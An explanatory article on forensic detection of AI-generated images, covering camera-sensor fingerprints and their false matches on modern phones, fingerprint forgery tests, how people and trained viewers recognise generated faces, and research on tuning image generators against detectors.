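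Generated images also contain regular noise. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) compared AI images with the fingerprints of smartphones. At the standard threshold, it found false matches for 61% of the images from Adobe Firefly Image 4 and all of those from ChatGPT 5. An examiner who treats a PCE above 60 as proof of a camera could therefore certify a generated picture as a photograph. Cropping the images to their centres removed these false matches without making genuine ones harder to find. Klier and Baier also built fingerprints for the generators, but these worked only on images made at the same requested resolution.

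### Patterns that phones add

The threshold of 60 dates from 2009, and phones have since changed what a photograph contains. Some of these changes make genuine matches harder to find. In high dynamic range (HDR) mode, a phone takes several exposures in quick succession and merges them. The hand moves slightly between exposures, so the phone has to align them, sometimes shifting different parts of the picture by different amounts. Pixels in the merged picture then no longer correspond to fixed places on the sensor. Software that straightens lines curved by the lens has a similar effect.

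Other changes cause false matches, because software adds the same pattern to pictures from many devices. *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (Butora and Bas, 2024) traces one such pattern to Adobe's Lightroom and Photoshop. When these programs converted a single flat colour from a high-precision format to an ordinary 8-bit image, the output usually contained a pattern that repeats every 128 pixels. The pattern did not depend on the picture's content, so photographs from unrelated cameras can share it.

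Apple's portrait mode adds a pattern for the sake of realism. The iPhone takes a normal picture, estimates the distance to each part of the scene and blurs the background to imitate a large lens. Blurring also removes the background's grain, which would look odd beside a sharp and slightly noisy face, so the phone adds artificial noise. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, model the blurred part of the final image Z as

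Z = Y′ + γ · G(Y′) · P + Φ

Y′ is the blurred picture and P is a base pattern, which the phone scales by a factor γ for the camera's light sensitivity and a factor G for local brightness. Φ is the remaining noise. Phones of the same model and software version share the same base pattern, and different models often share it too. All the examined phones from the iPhone 13 to the iPhone 15 that ran recent software had matching patterns.

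If an examiner builds a fingerprint from portrait pictures, it will include the base pattern, which can be much stronger than the PRNU. Other researchers had reported false matches among pictures from three iPhone 11 Pro owners. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues reproduced these matches, then removed nearly all of them by locating the base pattern and excluding the areas that contained it. One picture from the wrong phone scored 1.71 million when an older method used the phone's depth map to choose the areas to exclude, and 4.62 with the new method. Their score differs slightly from the PCE but has a similar scale. The correction was less complete on an iPhone 12 mini and an iPhone 15, where newer software seems to leave the artificial noise out of some blurred areas, such as edges.

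iPhone portraits count against the idea that real photographs contain sensor noise and generated ones don't. The scene is real, but software has replaced most of the sensor's noise in the background with computed noise. Such pictures aren't rare. About 18% of the 12-megapixel images in FFHQ, a widely used collection of face photographs, contained Apple's pattern. The pattern can also help to identify a genuine portrait. In a controlled test, the detector of Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found it in all but one of 402 portraits and in none of 9,677 other images.

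Samsung phones show a similar problem in their default photo mode. In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025) compared a fingerprint from one Galaxy S10 with pictures from the versions of the S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ sold outside the United States. Most scores were above 60 whichever phone had taken the picture. The pictures share a pattern of unclear origin that repeats along diagonals. Even pictures from the main and telephoto cameras of a single phone share it, although those cameras have separate sensors. Among the cheaper Galaxy A53 to A56, most scores exceeded 10,000 whether or not the fingerprint came from the phone that took the picture.

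The sensor's own pattern was still there under the diagonals. When the researchers built the S10 fingerprint from raw files, which skip the processing that adds the diagonals, they got no false matches at the threshold of 60 and found 94% of the true ones. The misses were HDR pictures. But an examiner must have the phone to take raw pictures with it, and the A-series models don't offer raw capture. Samsung seems to have dropped the diagonals from later S models, apart from traces in the S21+, but the A56, released in 2025, still has them.

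### A score corrected for the shared pattern

If phones of one model share a pattern, a picture from any of them will have an inflated score against all of their fingerprints. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, estimate that inflation and subtract it. Their corrected score is

corrected score = PCE for the candidate phone − average PCE for the other phones with the same model and software

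The study used 1,200 images, 40 from each of 30 recent phones. Half of each phone's images were used to build its fingerprint, and the other half were used for testing. All the images were taken with the phone's default processing and no digital zoom. Each comparison was between phones with the same model and software version, which is the hardest case. The table gives the share of true matches found when the threshold allowed 5% false matches.

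| Phone and software | Phones in group | Standard score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, version 1 | 5 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, version 2 | 3 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, version 3 | 2 | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
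| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 32.5% | 77.5% |

On iOS 26.1, keeping false matches down to 5% with the standard score required a threshold of 1,527, about 25 times the usual 60, and only 11.2% of true matches reached it. At that threshold, a missing match means almost nothing, even when the phone is known, because it occurs for 88.8% of the phone's own pictures and 95% of pictures from other phones, a likelihood ratio of 1.07. With the corrected score, which found 93.8% of true matches, the ratio is about 15. The sensor's pattern has evidently survived in these iPhones. The correction helped most of the other phones much less, so a shared pattern probably explains only part of their misses.

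The groups had at most six phones. In the groups of two, the 5% false positive rate means 2 wrong matches out of 40. Loison and colleagues consider 5% far too high for forensic work.

The correction also assumes that the true camera is among the candidates. Suppose a picture from phone A has a PCE of 1,600 for A, 1,500 for B, 1,480 for C and 1,550 for D. A's corrected score is 90 and D's is 23, so only A passes the threshold of 59 used for iOS 26.1. If the examiner never had phone A, the average for B and C is 1,490, D's corrected score rises to 60, and D becomes a false match. A generated picture has no true camera, so the assumption is always false for it. Loison and colleagues say the score is not yet suitable for real cases and suggest comparing each candidate with a fixed set of phones known not to be the source.

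### Copied fingerprints

Anyone with enough photographs from a camera can estimate its fingerprint, unlike the secret key in a camera that signs its files. A forger can therefore make a picture appear to come from a camera that never took it. In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen worked on ways to expose copied fingerprints, and their best-known method is the triangle test.

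The test makes use of a flaw in denoising. A filter never removes a scene completely, so every residual contains faint remnants of its photograph, and a fingerprint made from a set of photographs contains remnants of all of them. A copied fingerprint takes these remnants with it. The forged picture then resembles the particular photographs behind the copy more closely than a shared sensor would explain. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, computes the statistic

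T = the largest value of c(Y, i) · c(Y, j) · c(i, j) over all pairs of photographs i and j

Y is the questioned image, i and j are photographs that the forger might have used, and c is the correlation between two residuals. The three images are the corners of the triangle and the three correlations are its sides. Geradts decides whether T is unusually high by comparing it with the values for images from unrelated cameras, and expresses the difference in units of those values' typical spread.

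In November 2026, Geradts reported testing the statistic on simulated sensors of 128 by 128 pixels. Each of the 100 trials used one forged image and one innocent one. The statistic separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.999. It caught every forgery at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent images, and 99% of forgeries at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%.

These thresholds don't transfer to casework. A common rule of thumb is to treat any value more than three units above normal as suspicious. If the values for innocent images followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 0.1% of them, but it flagged 13%. The values for real photographs would be spread differently again, because real photographs contain compression and colour-interpolation traces, more varied scenes and noisier fingerprints. Geradts therefore advises examiners to set a new threshold using images of known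 origin from matching devices. The 1% figure is also unreliable, because 1% of 100 innocent images is a single image.

The innocent images made the task easier than a real case. They all came from a different camera and did not contain the copied fingerprint, so an ordinary PCE test would also have separated most of them from the forgeries. In a disputed case, the questioned picture has already matched the camera, and the examiner has to decide whether the pattern came from the sensor or from a copy. Genuine photographs from the imitated camera would test that, but the innocent images included none. The examiner also needs the photographs that the forger used, and Kirchner points out that the camera's owner may have to search through every picture they have ever made public to find them.

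## Ideal framing and polished surfaces

Anyone can judge how a picture looks, whereas comparing it with a camera's fingerprint takes software and a set of other photographs. Many generated images have a recognisable polish. The subject is in the centre of a balanced composition, the light is even and the background is softly blurred. Skin is smooth, and faces are symmetrical and close to average.

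This polish differs from mistakes such as a sixth finger or an eye with two pupils. Researchers at Northwestern University classified such mistakes in a taxonomy described by Kellogg Insight, but the mistakes have become rarer. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) said distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. In BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*, Amy Dawel, a psychologist at the Australian National University, says the best AI faces no longer contain obvious glitches and instead stand out for being unusually symmetrical and typical.

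### Why generators favour typical images

Developers and users push image generators towards typical faces in several ways. A generator that matched its training images perfectly would make unusual faces as often as they occur in the training set. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes a study by Dawel's group that gives a common explanation, which is that generators average the faces they learned from. Taken literally, averaging would produce the same face every time.

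Developers choose training images partly for their looks. For early versions of Stable Diffusion, a program predicted how people would rate each image for beauty on a ten-point scale, and the developers finished the training on images that scored above 5. Such a filter removes many of the dim, cluttered and badly framed pictures that people take. Microsoft researchers who ran a large online quiz wrote that a model's training data, not its architecture, is responsible for the aesthetic of its output, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025).

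Most diffusion models also use classifier-free guidance, which makes images match the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(x) + w · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x)]

Here x is the unfinished image, ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for that prompt. Larger values favour images that fit the prompt unmistakably. In an idealised version, the probability of generating an image is proportional to

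p(image) · p(prompt | image)^w

Suppose the prompt is "a dog" and the training images contain nine snapshots for every posed portrait. The caption "a dog" has a probability of 0.9 for a portrait, but only 0.3 for a snapshot, which also shows people and furniture. Portraits then make up 25% of the output at w = 1, 50% at w = 2, and 90% at w = 4. Real models follow this formula only approximately, but they also lose variety as they fit the prompt more closely.

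StyleGAN, a GAN known for its faces, has a similar control. The network first turns random numbers into a code v, and users can pull that code towards the average code v̄:

v′ = v̄ + ψ(v − v̄)

Setting ψ to 0.7, a common choice, moves every code 30% closer to the average. This avoids many malformed faces, which tend to come from unusual codes, but it also removes distinctive faces.

Developers may then tune a generator on human preferences. People compare pairs of images, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the generator learns to make images that this network scores highly. In theory, the best result of such tuning is

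new probability ∝ old probability · exp(r/β)

where r is the score and β sets how closely the generator must keep to its earlier behaviour. Suppose 60% of people prefer a polished picture to a plain one. Under the usual model of such choices, the scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the ratio of polished to plain pictures rises by a factor of about 58. A mild preference among raters can therefore become an almost uniform style.

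### Variety lost in newer generators

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found that better-looking generators gave a less faithful picture of the world. They tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image. Each generator made images of 200 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a separate classifier on each generator's images alone and tested it on real photographs. Such a classifier should recognise real dogs well if the generated dogs came in as many poses and settings as real ones.

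Classifiers trained on images prompted with only the category's name were less accurate on real photographs when the images came from newer generators. The generators that followed prompts best tended to produce the worst training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that newer generators have collapsed to a narrow, "aesthetic-centric" distribution.

They used two measures to check for this. Density counts how many generated images fall close to real ones, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Suppose four real photographs show a dog in a studio, a dog running, a dog half hidden by a sofa and a dog in the snow at night. If a hundred generated dogs all resemble the studio picture, density is high but coverage is only 25%, so the collection as a whole doesn't look real even though each image in it may look entirely real.

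The classifiers improved when the generators worked from longer prompts, in which a language model described real photographs in two or three sentences. The generated images still clustered too tightly, with high density and low coverage.

Strong guidance is unlikely to explain the decline, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a low guidance scale of 2 for the standard models. Lost variety isn't the whole explanation, because newer generators also reproduced texture and fine detail less faithfully, and classifiers that saw only the shapes in a scene came closer to matching classifiers trained on real images. Density and coverage don't measure where a subject is or how the scene is lit, so they are only indirect evidence for centred subjects and even light.

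### How well people recognise generated images

People are worse at recognising AI-generated images from newer models. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time and images from models released since 2025 54% of the time.

How close 54% is to guessing depends on how often the same people call real photographs AI-generated. If they also do so 54% of the time, they can't tell the two apart. If they do so only 20% of the time, their accuracy on an equal mixture of real and AI-generated images is 67%.

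Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found 54%, but for accuracy on real and generated images together. The 165 participants judged sets of 20 images drawn from a pool of 120, and their accuracy improved little with repeated attempts. Pavão had chosen difficult cases, including carefully curated Midjourney pictures, so people would probably do better on a generator's unselected output.

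People did somewhat better in the much larger Microsoft quiz. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. Participants did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. PetaPixel reports that GANs fooled people more often than any other generator in the quiz, with participants missing 55% of their images. GANs are older than diffusion models, so a newer type of generator isn't always harder to recognise.

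The Sunday Post describes a 2023 experiment in which 124 participants judged GAN-generated faces to be human 65% of the time, but real faces only 51% of the time. On an equal mixture of the two, their accuracy would be 43%, which is worse than guessing. Participants thought average, familiar and well-proportioned faces looked real, although these qualities were signs that a face was generated. Those who did badly were also confident that they had done well.

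People still overestimate their ability to spot AI faces. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research in which people relied on outdated visual cues, and even "super-recognisers", who have exceptional face-recognition skills, were fooled. According to PsyPost, super-recognisers reached 57% accuracy, about 7% better than motivated people with ordinary skills. Pooling the answers of small groups of super-recognisers raised accuracy further.

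Polish is also a poor sign that an artwork is AI-generated. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, Razak (2026) showed 33 high school art students six human-made works and six generated ones. The students recognised half of the generated works, although they looked for distorted anatomy and overly smooth rendering. The sample is small, but the students had some training in looking at pictures.

### Training people on faces

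Training can make people more suspicious without making them much more accurate. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an online experiment with 184 participants, a short training session raised accuracy by 3.69 percentage points. Trainees recognised more synthetic faces but became worse at recognising real ones.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, taught people to look for rendering errors. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* reports that trained super-recognisers caught 64% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 37% of the real faces. People with ordinary skills caught 51% and wrongly rejected 49%, so even after training they could barely tell fake faces from real ones. This was still an improvement, because untrained people had done worse than chance.

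*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which 45 people were trained to attend to six qualities of the whole face: symmetry, proportionality, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. In each of six blocks of 96 trials, participants saw a face, learned whether it was real or generated, and rated it on one of these qualities. Nobody told them how to use the ratings. On average, they rated AI faces as more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and human faces as more expressive, distinctive and memorable.

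All 45 participants then did better on faces that had not appeared in the training. Average accuracy nearly doubled, from roughly 40% to 80% according to BBC News Brasil's *Can you identify an AI-generated face?* (2026). The best participants made almost no mistakes.

The low starting point explains part of that gain. If half the faces are real, someone who is right 40% of the time would be right 60% of the time if they reversed every answer. Participants could already see a difference between real and generated faces but misread which was which. Correcting that would account for about 20 of the 40 points, and the rest must come from finer judgement.

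Dawel and colleagues also ran a test–retest control, which ruled out practice at the test as the cause. But the training combined the ratings with 576 labelled examples, and the control can't separate their effects. Some participants may have learned to recognise StyleGAN pictures by features other than the six qualities. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online with a new group. The training took less than an hour and improved identification by 30%, according to The Martlet, the university's student newspaper.

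A British programme called DISCERN-AI combines similar practice with explicit advice. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a session of 15 to 20 minutes in which trainees learn to distrust proportionate, familiar faces and highly polished images, and to treat memorable or quirky faces as more likely to be real. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on the programme, with 661 participants in total. People did worse than chance without the training and better than chance after it. A shortened version still worked 20 days later.

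After the programme, people caught more generated faces and rejected fewer real ones, so it had made them more accurate and not just more sceptical. Computer models that used the same cues reached 94%, so the cues contain more information than the trainees used.

### Whether the training will last

Dawel and colleagues argue that an image's broad qualities may remain useful for detection longer than artefacts, because they reflect biases inherent to generative AI. Evidence from Adamkiewicz and colleagues gives this some support. If newer generators produce an even narrower range of images from simple prompts, their images may still have a typical look after the mistakes disappear.

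But both training programmes used StyleGAN faces. StyleGAN2 appeared in 2019 and StyleGAN3 in 2021, and many AI-generated pictures now come from diffusion models. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the group still has to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces.

Even if a generator's default style stays the same, users can override it. Macdonald (2026), in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, notes that visual glitches can disappear with a software update or a different prompt. Users can also change the polish by asking for a casual snapshot with harsh flash, a tilted horizon and a stranger's elbow in the frame. Such a prompt adds some of the variety that the generator would not have supplied by itself, much as the longer descriptions did in the tests by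 Adamkiewicz and colleagues.

Developers can also change the default. Preference tuning favours polish only because raters do, and a developer can reward realism instead. The generator RealGen, for example, is trained with detector scores as a reward. Developers can also adjust the settings that pull images towards the average. Raising StyleGAN's ψ from 0.7 to 1 restores the full spread of its faces but also produces more failed images.

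Finally, people choose which pictures to publish. If 90% of a generator's pictures look artificial, someone who makes 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one that doesn't, and viewers may see only that one. Training that works on a random sample of a generator's output could therefore fail on the pictures that reach the public, and fraudsters have more reason than most people to choose carefully.

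### False alarms on real photographs

Professional photographers achieve the same polish by centring the subject, softening the light, blurring the background with a wide aperture and retouching the skin. Generators learned much of the look from their pictures, because developers select training data with aesthetic filters that favour them.

The same cue can therefore mean different things in different collections. Suppose 60% of generated portraits look polished, compared with 10% of casual snapshots and 80% of studio portraits. If the real photographs in a collection are snapshots, a polished look raises the odds that a picture is generated sixfold. If they are studio portraits, it multiplies those odds by 0.75, so it counts slightly in favour of a real photograph. Someone checking the staff pictures on a company's website, which are often studio portraits, should give the look almost no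 weight.

Phones now give amateur pictures the same polish. Portrait mode blurs the background, and camera apps brighten faces and smooth skin, often without the user asking. DISCERN-AI's trainees learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, because neither helps separate real faces from generated ones. Such features can also mislead detection software, as happened when Hive analysed the slightly blurred café video of Netanyahu.

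A false accusation can also change how people value the work. Razak found that students rated generated art as less creative than human-made art, and also marked down human-made works they wrongly believed a machine had made.

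## Training an image generator against detectors

Developers can reward an image generator for producing images that a detector scores as real, just as they reward it for images that people like. The generator then learns to remove the tells that the detector uses, which can happen within a single training run. GANs have worked this way since 2014. More recently, researchers have tuned already trained diffusion models against existing detectors.

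### The best discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the GAN as a contest over one number. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z). The number is

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

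D's training raises V, and G's training lowers it.

Suppose cameras produce a particular image with probability p and the generator produces it with probability q. That image then contributes p · log D + q · log(1 − D) to V. An unrestricted discriminator can choose its output for each image separately, so the best value is the one at which the slope of this expression is zero:

p/D − q/(1 − D) = 0, which gives D = p/(p + q)

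The best discriminator's output, p/(p + q), equals 1/(1 + q/p), so it depends only on the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example with three levels of fine grain, the best discriminator outputs 0.29 for low-grain images, 0.56 for medium and 0.75 for high. After the generator improves, the outputs are 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55. If the generator matched the real distribution exactly, p would equal q and the best discriminator would output 1/2 for every image.

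Against the best discriminator, V works out as

V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical. In the grain example, V falls from −1.262 to −1.381 as the generator improves, close to its minimum of −log 4, or about −1.386. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that if the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely, that distribution converges to the real one.

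### What a real discriminator misses

Neither condition holds in practice. Both players are networks with a limited number of parameters, so each can represent only some of the possible functions. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the two in turn, one step each, because training the discriminator to completion every time would have taken too much computation. With a finite set of photographs, the discriminator would also have overfitted, learning those particular photographs instead of what photographs have in common.

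The generator learns only from changes in the discriminator's output, so training doesn't push it to correct a feature that has no effect on that output. Suppose the discriminator measures only grain, and a second, independent feature differs between real and generated images as much as grain did at the start. Training could make the grain match perfectly, and the discriminator would then output 1/2 for every image. A detector that measured the second feature would still be right 65% of the time.

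Only the best possible discriminator can show, by outputting 1/2 for every image, that the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. StyleGAN, for example, was trained against a discriminator, but Frank and colleagues could still recognise its faces from their frequency spectra.

The two networks also have to improve at roughly the same pace. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, so the generator gets almost no signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. This has the same end point, but when D outputs 0.01, the signal reaching the generator is 99 times as strong. If the generator trains for too long against an outdated discriminator, it can collapse, producing the same image from many different random inputs.

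### Detector scores as a reward

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to FLUX.1-dev, an already trained latent diffusion model. It used two published detectors instead of training a discriminator from scratch. Forensic-Chat detects visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. OmniAID detects less visible traces, including frequency artefacts and abnormal noise. A third score measures how well the picture fits the prompt, so the generator cannot gain by ignoring the prompt.

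The detectors' scores serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of images, and training compares each image's scores with the group average and makes the better images more likely. If a detector gives three images a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of being real, it rates all three as probably fake, but the third still earns a positive reward because it scores above the 20% average. The generator can therefore improve even while the detector correctly classifies all its images as fake.

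RealGen also includes a small language model that expands short prompts, adding detail and some ordinary imperfections. Ye and colleagues trained this rewriter first and then the diffusion model, using the same kind of reward for both. The whole process took about 230 steps on eight GPUs.

Ye and colleagues tested the tuned generator on prompts that describe 1,000 real photographs. Two of the judges, the specialised detector Effort and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5, had not been used in training. They prompted GPT-5 to look closely at the places where generated images often go wrong. The scores are average probabilities that an image is real, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate test, GPT-5 chose the more realistic picture from a pair containing one generated and one real image. For comparison, Ye and colleagues also tuned the generator on PickScore and HPSv2.1, two models that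 predict which images people prefer.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Effort | GPT-5 | Chosen over a real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.85 | 43.03 | 12.61% |
| Tuned on PickScore | 12.75 | 45.15 | 22.96% |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 11.46 | 39.00 | 19.12% |
| Tuned on detector scores | 31.71 | 92.79 | 43.41% |
| Tuned on detector scores, with prompt rewriting | 38.35 | 96.73 | 50.15% |

Tuning on human preference made the images slightly easier for Effort, the held-out detector, to recognise, while tuning on detector scores more than doubled Effort's average (a higher average means weaker detection). Ye and colleagues conclude that the generator learned realism in general and did not merely overfit to the two detectors in the reward. The results for OmniAID, one of those two, support this conclusion. Without prompt rewriting, OmniAID's average rose by 16.5 points, from 21.32 to 37.85,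 and Effort's rose by a similar 16.9 points, even though the generator had not trained against Effort.

### High scores from GPT-5, low scores from Effort

GPT-5 rated almost all of the final images as real, while Effort's average score still leaned towards fake, most likely because the two respond to different things. GPT-5's prompt directed it to visible flaws, which Forensic-Chat had also penalised during training, so GPT-5 was not a very independent judge. Effort scores features that a viewer may not be able to see.

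Generators with no such training show a similar gap. SeedDream 3.0 scored 79.92 with GPT-5 and 8.91 with Effort, and GPT-Image-1 scored 70.98 and 5.70. A high GPT-5 score is evidence that a picture looks convincing, but weak evidence that its statistical traces are gone.

The generator did not completely fool even the detectors used in its reward. OmniAID's average reached only 47.20 with prompt rewriting. Longer training might have raised it, but the published results cover only one training length.

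An average score also doesn't determine the detection rate. Effort's average of 31.71 could mean that about a third of the images scored near 100 and the rest near 0, or that every image scored about 32. With a threshold of 50, Effort would miss a third of the images in the first case and none in the second. The results table also has no row for real photographs. If they average 95 on Effort, the detector still separates them well from the generated images, but if they average 40, it barely does.

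Some traces probably survived the training, which adjusted the network that removes noise but apparently left Flux's decoder unchanged. Every RealGen picture should therefore still carry whatever peaks and loss of fine detail that decoder produces. Ye and colleagues did not train a new detector on RealGen's images, which would have been the best way to find out how many traces remained.

### Training both sides in turn

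In a GAN, the discriminator keeps training as the generator improves, but the detectors used to train RealGen never changed. *UniGenDet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as co-evolution, but it has the same limitation. One model first learns both to generate images and to detect generated ones. The detector is then frozen while the generator learns to make its internal features resemble those the detector computes from real photographs, so the detector is never updated against the improved generator.

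In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) updated both the generator and the detector. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to fool a detector built on ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a penalty that kept each picture close to the one the unmodified generator would have made. They then trained the detector further on 20,000 of the resulting images, along with real photographs and its earlier training data. They tested the detector on seven outside collections, four of them gathered from social media and online art communities. Its average accuracy, with real and generated images weighted equally, rose from 63.5% to 78.1% after one round, 79.4% after two and 80.1% after three.

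Extra training data explains only part of the gain. On five of the collections, adding ordinary images from the same generator raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, while adding images tuned to fool the detector raised it by 13.1. Without the penalty, the pictures became much worse and average accuracy on the seven collections rose only to 74.7%.

Cao and colleagues then tuned the generator against three detectors. When they plotted the resulting images by one detector's features, the images largely overlapped, so the three detectors evidently had similar weaknesses. This may be why Effort's score rose along with OmniAID's in the RealGen tests. But these shared weaknesses don't extend to every generator's images. On BigGAN images, whose spectra contain an unusual grid, the ResNet-50 detector scored 50.0% before the extra training and 49.4% after it.

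*SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar contest between an image editor and a detector. The editor alters real photographs according to written instructions. The detector is a multimodal language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and its reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. On an outside test collection, the detector's accuracy rose from 69.6% before the contest to 72.1% after a round against the original editor. Two more rounds, each against an editor trained to beat the latest detector, raised it to 76.0% and then 79.5%.

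Training the detector for longer on the first set of edits gave 74.3%, even with 4.7 times the computing budget. Training it on fresh photographs edited by the original editor gave 73.7%. So on this collection, most of the later gain depended on an editor that kept learning. On a second collection, the longer training did slightly better than one round against a trained editor (88.0% versus 87.6%), but the full contest reached 92.2%.

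Bao and colleagues also show that rewarding the editor only for fooling the detector can make a detector trained on its edits less accurate. Normally the editor earned nothing unless a separate model confirmed that it had carried out the instruction. When they removed this condition, the typical edit became 27% smaller, and the editor fooled the detector slightly more often. A detector trained on these barely altered pictures then recognised only 38.2% of real photographs as real, and its overall accuracy fell to 66.7%, lower than at the start of the round.

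A detector that improves against one generator can also become less accurate on images from another. In the last round, the detector's average accuracy on ten unfamiliar generators rose from 90.2% to 92.8%, but its accuracy on images from one of them, Janus, fell from 86.5% to 73.1%.

Both studies suggest that a detector can learn a lot from images made to fool it, but they don't show whether the generator or the detector would come out ahead if training went on longer. Bao and colleagues trained the editor only twice, and the penalty used by Cao and colleagues kept their generator from changing very much. Both studies also mainly report accuracy on outside collections, which measures how well the detector generalises but not how often the newest generator still fools it.

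### How quickly a detector can lose ground

Tuning a generator against a detector is quick. RealGen needed about 230 steps to double the score from a detector not used in its training. Cao and colleagues took about 25 GPU-hours to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generate the 20,000 images, compared with about 20 GPU-hours for ordinary generation alone. Retraining the ResNet-50 detector took another six. With a larger detector, tuning and generation took 30 GPU-hours, and retraining took 28.

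At these costs, either side can respond to the other within days, so a detector that nobody updates is at a serious disadvantage. Such a detector also loses accuracy when nobody is training a generator against it, but at a rate that depends on how quickly new generators come into use.

Keeping a detector's code private offers limited protection. Reinforcement learning like RealGen's uses only the detector's scores, so a detector that allows unlimited queries could in principle serve as a reward. Whoever does the tuning also needs a generator whose parameters they can change, which ordinary users of a hosted service don't have.

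### A ceiling for every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, calculated how far detection must decline if the generated distribution really does approach the real one. Their bound, which holds for any two distributions and therefore for images as well, is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The earlier result implies that a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The best possible curve on a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate therefore starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1 and then stays level. The space above the curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area under the curve is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the formula above.

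For the grain example, the bound is 0.755 when TV is 0.3 and 0.549 when TV is 0.05. The actual AUCs, 0.685 and about 0.54, are lower because TV alone doesn't determine the ROC curve. But the bound can't be tightened in general. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any real distribution, some generated distribution and detector reach it exactly.

A detector can achieve useful error rates only if the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated files is large. An AUC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and catching 90% of generated files while wrongly flagging 1% of real ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

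It is much harder to establish whether TV is shrinking. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so no collection of images is large enough to estimate the probability of each possible picture. Text poses the same problem. Sadasivan and colleagues simplified it by sorting the word fragments that a language model uses into five groups and comparing only the sequences of groups. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text. Grouping the fragments can't increase TV, so these estimates are lower limits. Their decline makes a decline in the full TV more plausible but doesn't prove it.

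### Why fooling one detector is not enough

The bound guarantees that every detector does badly when the total variation distance is small, but a single detector can also fail when the distance is large.

Suppose a frozen detector flags low-grain images, and a developer rewards the generator for avoiding the flag. The generator could start giving every image high grain. The detector would then catch no generated images, while still wrongly flagging 20% of real photographs. But only 30% of real photographs have high grain, so TV would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, making the generator easier to detect. A new detector that flags high-grain images would be right 85% of the time, compared with 65% for the best detector before the tuning. This is a simple case of the collapse that Goodfellow and colleagues warned about.

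Practical systems try to prevent such extremes. RealGen's reward includes how well the image fits the prompt, and Cao and colleagues penalised large changes to the picture. Neither measure forces the generator to match the full distribution of real images.

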